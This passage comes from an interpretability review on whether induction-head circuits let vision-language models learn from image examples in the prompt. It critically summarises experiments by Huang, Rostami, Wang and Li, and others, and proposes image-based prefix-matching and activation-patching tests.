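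Only a minority of heads may strictly copy what they see, if any do. Lietzow and colleagues found that only a few late heads wrote the pictured colour directly. Their measure also doesn't show whether those heads got the colour from the image, because a late head could pick up "blue" from a text position where an earlier head had already written it.

A head that takes a word from an image token may only be copying it. In late layers, the logit lens decodes many image tokens to fitting words. A head that reads such a token only has to pass on a vector that is already close to the word, while a head that reads the same patch in a middle layer would have to convert the vector first. Applying the same head's output-value circuit to image vectors from earlier and later layers would help distinguish copying from conversion.

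For photographs, the missing experiment would combine the controlled swap of Huangfu and colleagues with the projection in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*. An experimenter could repaint a bus from red to blue, hold each head's attention fixed and check whether its direct contribution switches from "red" to "blue". Removing only that contribution from the head's output would then show how much the answer depends on it. The test should use heads selected on other pictures and cover colour, shape and object names, since a head that copies one may ignore the others.

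## Do induction heads work over images in in-context learning?

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changes to the model's weights. In multimodal in-context learning, the examples contain pictures as well as text. Small transformers trained on synthetic data can do this with an induction circuit, but there is much less evidence that full-size vision-language models do. In one experiment with only 50 questions, removing five heads that attend to the correct label in the examples lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%. Several models also copy labels without matching the query picture to the right example.

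### What the circuit has to do

Suppose a prompt contains three labelled photographs, followed by one without a label:

| Picture | Label |
|---|---|
| Heron standing in a river | blick |
| Red bus | dax |
| Lighthouse | toma |
| Heron in flight | ? |

The right answer is "blick". The labels are invented, so the model cannot know the answer from training and has to get it from the first example. An induction-like circuit would need three steps:

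1. *Bind.* The position of "blick" takes up information about the picture before it.
2. *Match.* The last position takes up information about the flying heron, and a head there compares it with what each label position holds.
3. *Copy.* The head attends to "blick" and raises its logit.

In the text circuit, a previous-token head links each token to the one before it by attending one position back. When a label follows an image, that position holds only the last of perhaps several hundred image tokens, or a marker that closes the image. Attending to that token is enough only if it already contains a summary of the image. Otherwise, some other head at the label has to attend to the image tokens directly.

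Matching is also harder than in text, because the head has to compare the two herons by similarity. Copying is no harder, because the label is a word, and Olsson and colleagues' copying test works unchanged. A head could therefore pass that test and still be unable to match pictures.

If earlier layers turn both pictures into something close to the word "heron", an ordinary text induction head could match them and copy what followed the first, without comparing any visual features.

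### A two-layer model with two kinds of input

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on synthetic data, which let them control the training data and follow the circuit as it formed. Each sequence has eight examples and a query:

$$x_1,x'_1,\ell_1,\;\;x_2,x'_2,\ell_2,\;\;\dots,\;\;x_8,x'_8,\ell_8,\;\;x_q,x'_q .$$

Here $x_i$ is an item from the first modality, which stands in for text, $x'_i$ is an item from the second, which stands in for images, and $\ell_i$ is the label they share. Each item is a random variation on the typical vector $\mu_k$ of its class:

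$$x=\frac{\mu_k+\varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}} ,$$

where $\eta$ is noise and $\varepsilon$ sets how much members of a class differ. The model therefore has to match items by similarity, as with the two herons, but each item takes up only one position.

The researchers train the transformer in two stages, as is common for vision-language models. They first train it on the first modality alone. They then add the second through a projector, which acts as a connector, and train both together.

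A model could do well on such data by memorising each class's label. To measure in-context learning separately, Huang and colleagues tested the models on classes that were not in the training data and on familiar classes with permuted labels. The models tended to learn more from the prompt and memorise less when the data had more classes, more repetition of a class within a prompt and more variation within a class.

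After training on 8,192 classes in the first modality, the model needed only 256 classes in the second to learn from examples in the prompt. Huang and colleagues infer that the model acquires this ability from the first modality, and the second only has to connect to it. The effect of model size is consistent with this, because larger models memorised more and needed more varied data to learn from the prompt when trained on one modality, but needed less variety in the second stage.

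This asymmetry comes from the order of training and the layout of the prompt, not from anything special about text. It reversed when the researchers trained both modalities together from scratch. In the setting with the most repetition, raising the number of classes in the second modality from 2,048 to 8,192 increased accuracy from 56–59% to 88–96%. With 2,048 classes in the second modality, adding classes to the first made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues point out that each label comes directly after the second-modality item, so a head that attends one position back reaches that item first.

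The way a model encodes position also matters. Older transformers add a separate vector for each position. Most current language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the attention score depends on the distance between them. In the small models, rotary embeddings weakened the previous-token head and lowered in-context accuracy, whether the task used one modality or two. Huang and colleagues suggest that rotation gives the model a less distinct signal for the previous position. The disadvantage shrinks with more varied data, and with short prompts every type of position encoding they tried could reach nearly perfect accuracy. Rotary embeddings evidently don't prevent these heads from forming in larger models, since the Llama 2 models that earlier work searched for induction and retrieval heads also use them.

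The quality of the second modality's vectors also limited the results. With only a projector, accuracy fell as these vectors became longer. Adding a pretrained encoder helped more than enlarging the projector by the same number of parameters. With images of handwritten characters, the whole model learned better from examples when the encoder classified the images more accurately.

### Measuring the circuit as it forms

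Attention patterns in these models can be too diffuse to recognise by eye, so Huang and colleagues tracked four quantities during training:

- *Previous-token strength:* the average attention from each position to the one before it.
- *Induction strength:* the average attention from the query to the labels of examples of its own class.
- *Label attention:* the total attention from the query to all labels in the prompt.
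- *Context-label accuracy:* how often the predicted label is any of the labels in the prompt, right or wrong.

If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of positions that hold the matching labels and $t$ is the query's position, the induction strength is

$$\text{IndStrength}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{P}}A_{t,j}.$$

Across training runs with one modality, accuracy correlated most strongly with previous-token strength in the first layer (0.72), followed by context-label accuracy (0.65) and induction strength in the second layer (0.61). With two modalities, the strongest correlation was with induction strength (0.70), and the correlation with context-label accuracy fell to 0.02. The two-modality models almost always answered with a label from the prompt, so context-label accuracy hardly varied between runs, but they still differed in how often they chose the right label. Huang and colleagues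 conclude that training on the second modality refines an existing induction circuit rather than building a new one.

They also argue that the first step is unchanged, with a head that attends one position back. They cite a negligible correlation between accuracy and attention two positions back, where the first-modality item now sits. But a table in their appendix gives that correlation as 0.48, not far below the 0.58 for one position back, so this first step may have changed more than they suggest.

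Removing heads gives stronger evidence than the correlations. Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 19.9% without the strongest previous-token head and to 6.2% without the strongest induction head. With the default settings, the eight examples come from only two classes, so picking either label at random would score about 50%. Guessing among all 16 labels would score 6.2%, so the model seems to have stopped copying from the prompt without the strongest induction head.

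Another test is closer to the heron prompt, which has pictures but no descriptions. When the researchers replaced every item in the first modality with zeros, accuracy fell to 6.3%, so the model could not learn from the second modality alone. When they replaced the second modality instead, accuracy fell to 33.6%. Huang and colleagues take these results as proof that the model combines the two. However, strings of zeros were also new to the model, so they may have disrupted it regardless of what information they removed.

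### The same measures in Qwen2.5-VL

Huang and colleagues then looked for these heads among the 576 attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They used Open-MI, a task much like the heron prompt, in which the model gives a picture one of two labels from the examples. For comparison, they ranked heads in Qwen2.5-3B, the text-only model that Qwen2.5-VL-3B is built on, after replacing each example picture with the name of what it shows.

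For each type of head, previous-token and induction, seven of the ten highest-ranked in the vision-language model are among the top 20 in the text model, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The circuit therefore seems to come from the language model. But the labels are words in both versions of the task, so both models could use the same heads to copy labels even if matching pictures takes different heads from matching words.

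The researchers next removed the top heads and tested the model on 50 other questions.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 5 previous-token heads | 65% |
| Top 5 induction heads | 58% |
| Both groups | 56% |
| Guessing | 50% |

This is the most direct evidence that induction heads support in-context learning from images in a full-size model, but it is weak. The drop from 74% to 58% amounts to eight questions, and the experiment has no comparison with removing five random heads.

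Induction strength also doesn't isolate matching, because it counts attention to the correct label without subtracting attention to the wrong one. A head that attends equally to every label can therefore score well. The previous-token heads are even less certain to be part of the circuit. Three of the top five are in layers 19 and 31 of 36, which is late for the circuit's first step, and a head that attends one position back from the label reaches at most the end of the image.

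In a final experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 Open-MI examples. Induction strength rose along with accuracy, while previous-token strength stayed flat. Throughout, every answer was one of the labels in the prompt, so the model could already copy, and training made it better at choosing which label to copy. They call the step from small models to full-size ones a "qualitative bridge" that they have not fully verified.

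### Copying without matching

If matching is harder than copying, a model should sometimes copy the wrong label. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) reported this for early multimodal models, which tended to repeat the last example's answer. When the examples were chosen for their similarity to the query, the models did no better than picking the most common answer in the examples.

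*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) found that copying can make in-context examples lower a model's accuracy. Rostami tested eleven open models, with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters, on photographs from four CIFAR classes. Qwen2-VL-2B classified 94% correctly without examples, 43% with one correctly labelled example, and 38% with 64. Its answers were always valid labels, so the drop wasn't a formatting problem.

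With one example, the model repeated that example's label 83% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the drop. The example has the right label for about a quarter of the queries, so a model that copies it on 83% of them and answers the other 17% correctly would score at most 42%. With more examples, the model repeated the last label only 35% to 42% of the time, so copying the last label explains less of the drop. The model may still copy labels from earlier examples, which this measure would not detect.

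Rostami counts eight of the eleven models as losing accuracy on CIFAR. This grouping is loose, since one model he classes as resistant fell from 100% to 71%. In some of the weakest models, much of the drop came from malformed answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model, also fell from 88% to 12% with four examples before partly recovering, but this was a single run on a few dozen queries.

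To test whether models can learn from the pictures, Rostami replaced the class names with arbitrary words, as in the heron prompt. Most of the open models stayed near the 25% expected from guessing, but two learned the new labels. With 16 examples, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 80% on CIFAR and 98% on drawings of simple shapes, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 61% on CIFAR with its largest number of examples. All four commercial models he tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, also improved, to between 50% and 89%. Some full-size models can therefore connect a new label to a picture and apply it to another picture of the same kind. We can't tell from these scores whether they use induction heads to do this.

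### Where extra training restores the ability

Rostami next asked which part of Qwen2-VL-2B prevents it from learning the arbitrary labels. He froze the model and trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, in one region at a time. The table gives accuracy on arbitrary labels with 16 examples.

| Region with the adapter | Shapes | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 34% |
| Connector | 91% | 69% |
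| First third of the layers | 96% | 64% |
| Middle third | 63% | 59% |
| Last third | 8% | 23% |
| All layers | 94% | 65% |

The early and late adapters were about the same size, so the difference comes from their location. Rostami concludes that the fault occurs where the model first integrates pictures with their labels, rather than where it reads out the answer.

This would fit an induction circuit. A label position has to take in information about its image before a head in a later layer can find that position, so improvements in the last layers may come too late. Better vectors from the connector would also make similar images easier to match, as in Huang and colleagues' small models. But an adapter shows where extra weights can compensate for a fault, and the fault itself may be elsewhere. The experiment also identifies regions of the model rather than individual heads. The contrast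 is less sharp in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the late adapter reached 59% on CIFAR and the middle one 77%.

A more serious doubt is that Rostami describes the training inconsistently. In his equation, the adapter's target is the arbitrary label, but in his written procedure it is the true class name. If the written procedure is right, the late adapter may have scored 8% because it learned to answer "square" where the test expected an invented word.

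An adapter trained with a fixed set of arbitrary labels could also memorise them. The best evidence against memorisation is Rostami's test on new tasks. Rostami trained one adapter on shapes, covering the connector and the first two thirds of the layers, and tested it without further training. Qwen2-VL-2B rose from around chance to 71% on CIFAR and 60% on pictures of clothing, while InternVL3-2B reached only 36% and 43%. The adapter therefore seems to improve the use of examples in general, though the size of the improvement varies greatly between models.

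### Black pictures in the examples

If a model matches the query to the example pictures, hiding those pictures should lower its scores. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) tested this on captioning with seven models, including LLaVA-1.5, Idefics2 and OpenFlamingo. They kept the example captions and replaced the example pictures with black images. Most models scored about the same, and both versions of InstructBLIP improved on two of the three datasets.

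Removing the pictures had more varied effects. The base version of Idefics2 and one version of InstructBLIP did much worse, especially with few examples, while the LLaVA models and the other InstructBLIP did better. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that Idefics2 did worse because captions without pictures no longer resembled the alternating pictures and text it was trained on. A black picture preserves that layout, so it is a cleaner test of whether a picture's content matters.

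The researchers conclude that the models learn from the text of the examples and don't "see" the pictures. That is a fair description of these captioning results, but the models had little need for the example pictures in this test. A separate image model had already selected the training photographs most similar to the query, and the researchers put the closest one last. If the query shows a heron in a river, the captions of the selected photographs will probably mention birds and water, and a model can borrow from those captions without using the pictures.

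The result therefore shows that models can do without the pictures when the captions are enough, but not that they cannot match pictures when they have to. When the labels are arbitrary, a black picture removes the only clue to the right label. The models are also from 2023 and 2024, and two families were designed for single-picture prompts. LLaVA-1.5's score fell to zero with eight or more examples.

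### Copying a label or learning a rule

Examples can also show a model which question to answer, and a different kind of head may handle that. In text models, function-vector heads produce a vector that summarizes the task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers can insert this vector into another prompt to make the model perform the same task. The vector represents a rule that applies to new items, whereas an induction head copies one earlier item.

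Researchers disagree about whether induction heads or function-vector heads drive in-context learning in text models. Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts later words in a text than earlier ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that removing function-vector heads does more damage to few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right after a handful of examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports both patterns in the same three text models. Removing function-vector heads hurts few-shot accuracy more, while removing induction heads hurts Olsson's measure more. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure. Architecture also matters, since the two models with grown or repeated layers depend more on induction heads than the ordinary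 model does.

To answer the heron prompt, a model has to look up the label in the examples, because no general rule connects herons with "blick". Other picture tasks require it to work out a rule from the examples. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses pictures in which one object differs from the majority in colour or shape. Only the examples show whether to answer with the colour or the shape. A text version describes the same objects in a sentence. The table gives accuracy with no examples and with four.

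| Model | Text, none | Text, four | Pictures, none | Pictures, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 88.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% | 80.5% | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% | 91.4% | 44.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% | 89.7% | 48.0% | 78.8% |

The examples help in both versions, but less with pictures. The gap ranges from 4 points in the larger Qwen model to 25 in the smaller one.

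Wang and Li then measured attention from the example labels to the pictures. In the middle layers, it peaked on the object that justified the label, whether or not the model answered correctly. This resembles the binding step. The last position attended to the labels and those objects only in later layers, after the labels' own attention had spread out again. Wang and Li conclude that the model works out the rule but fails to transfer it to the query.

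Any induction circuit has to bind in an earlier layer than it copies, so the order of these events is not evidence of a failure. A label also doesn't lose the information it took from the picture when its attention moves elsewhere, since the residual stream can preserve it. Showing that transfer breaks down would require the same measurements to give different results on the text version.

Wang and Li's interventions don't settle whether induction heads work over images. Spreading attention evenly over the image tokens lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 69.1% to 45.4%, about what it scores without examples. If the change also covers the query image, as the description suggests, the score may have dropped just because the model could no longer pick out the objects it had to compare. Gemma-3-27B's score fell to zero, which suggests the intervention did more general damage. The 69.1% also differs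 from the 63.6% they report elsewhere for what appears to be the same condition.

They also tried to repair the transfer by adding the labels' middle-layer attention pattern to the query's attention in later layers. Across four tasks and four models, this raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points, compared with a gap of up to 25 points. This suggests that the missing transfer is not mainly due to where the query attends.

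### When examples turn a model towards the picture

In-context examples can correct errors in larger models. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures that contradict patterns learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. Models often answer "two" when asked how many legs are visible. The researchers gave the models up to 32 examples of the same task, balanced across answers and, where possible, between normal and altered pictures.

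With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on normal ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on normal ones. This difference suggests that the examples taught more than the answer format, which should have helped equally on both kinds of picture. The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and small models scored about the same with shuffled labels, so they seem to have made little use of the examples' content. Rostami found the same insensitivity in Qwen2-VL-2B.

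These gains probably don't come from copying a label from a matching picture. The three-legged peacock needn't resemble any example with three legs, and the balanced answers give no advantage to any one label. More plausibly, the examples convey the rule "count what is visible", which is closer to what a function vector does. This is an inference, since Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test either kind of head. The examples may also just warn the model that some pictures are unusual, which could be tested by giving it a written warning with no examples.

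The researchers looked at attention to two groups of image tokens. "Prior cues" decode to words such as "peacock", which support the expected answer, and "grounding cues" decode to what the question is about, such as the legs. With 16 examples, attention shifted from prior cues to grounding cues in all four models.

They also hid the prior cues from Qwen3-VL-32B without giving it any examples. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 points on counting and 15.0 on colour, and hiding the same number of random tokens helped less, so the cues contribute to the errors. But this doesn't show that examples work by reducing attention to the cues, since examples could improve the answers in a different way.

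Examples did not reliably improve counting itself. They helped less with altered animals that had four or five legs. On drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, where no expectation about the count could mislead the model, the gains were inconsistent, and accuracy for 10 and 15 shapes was lower with examples than without them.

### The missing image test

None of these experiments measures the matching step over pictures in a full-size model. A brief literature search found no prefix-matching test over image tokens in such a model, though one may exist. The closest test is Li and colleagues' identical-image retrieval, which measures attention to the repeated picture, not to what follows it.

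That difference is easy to overlook even in text. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), which also computes the score on repeated random tokens, describes the attended token in one place as the one the model should generate next and in another as the earlier copy of the current token. With images, a head that attends from the flying heron to the standing one matches similar pictures, but it could copy the label only if it attended to "blick".

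A test used on speech models could be adapted for images. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) looks for tokens that occurred earlier in the prompt and computes separate prefix-matching scores for speech and text, averaged over 120 sequences. It then takes the 50 highest-scoring heads for each modality and identifies the speech heads that are not in the text group. This comparison can show whether the two modalities share induction heads.

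The method requires tokens that repeat exactly, so for most vision-language models the unit would have to be a whole picture. In a prompt with $n$ labelled pictures, one could score each head by

$$m_h=A^h_{t,\ell_+}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{\ell_i\neq \ell_+}A^h_{t,\ell_i},$$

where $t$ is the last position, $\ell_+$ is the label of the matching picture and the sum runs over the other labels. A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to each of "blick", "dax" and "toma" scores zero. One that gives them 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 scores 0.27. Averaging over many prompts with shuffled positions would keep a head that always attends to the first or last label from scoring well.

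The query could first be an exact copy of an example picture, then another photograph of the same bird, then a heron of a different species. Heads that succeed only on exact copies would be matching image vectors, while those that succeed on all three would be matching something closer to a concept. Running the same prompts with words in place of the pictures would show whether the heads that perform induction over text also perform it over images.

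Activation patching could then test the binding step. In a second run, the experimenter swaps the heron and the bus, so that "blick" follows the bus and "dax" follows the standing heron. The experimenter then copies the vectors at these two label positions from the second run into the first, at a layer after information from the pictures has reached the labels. This changes which picture each label is bound to but leaves the words and image tokens the same. If the answer switches from "blick" to "dax", the model used the pictures bound to the labels to produce its answer, as an induction circuit would.
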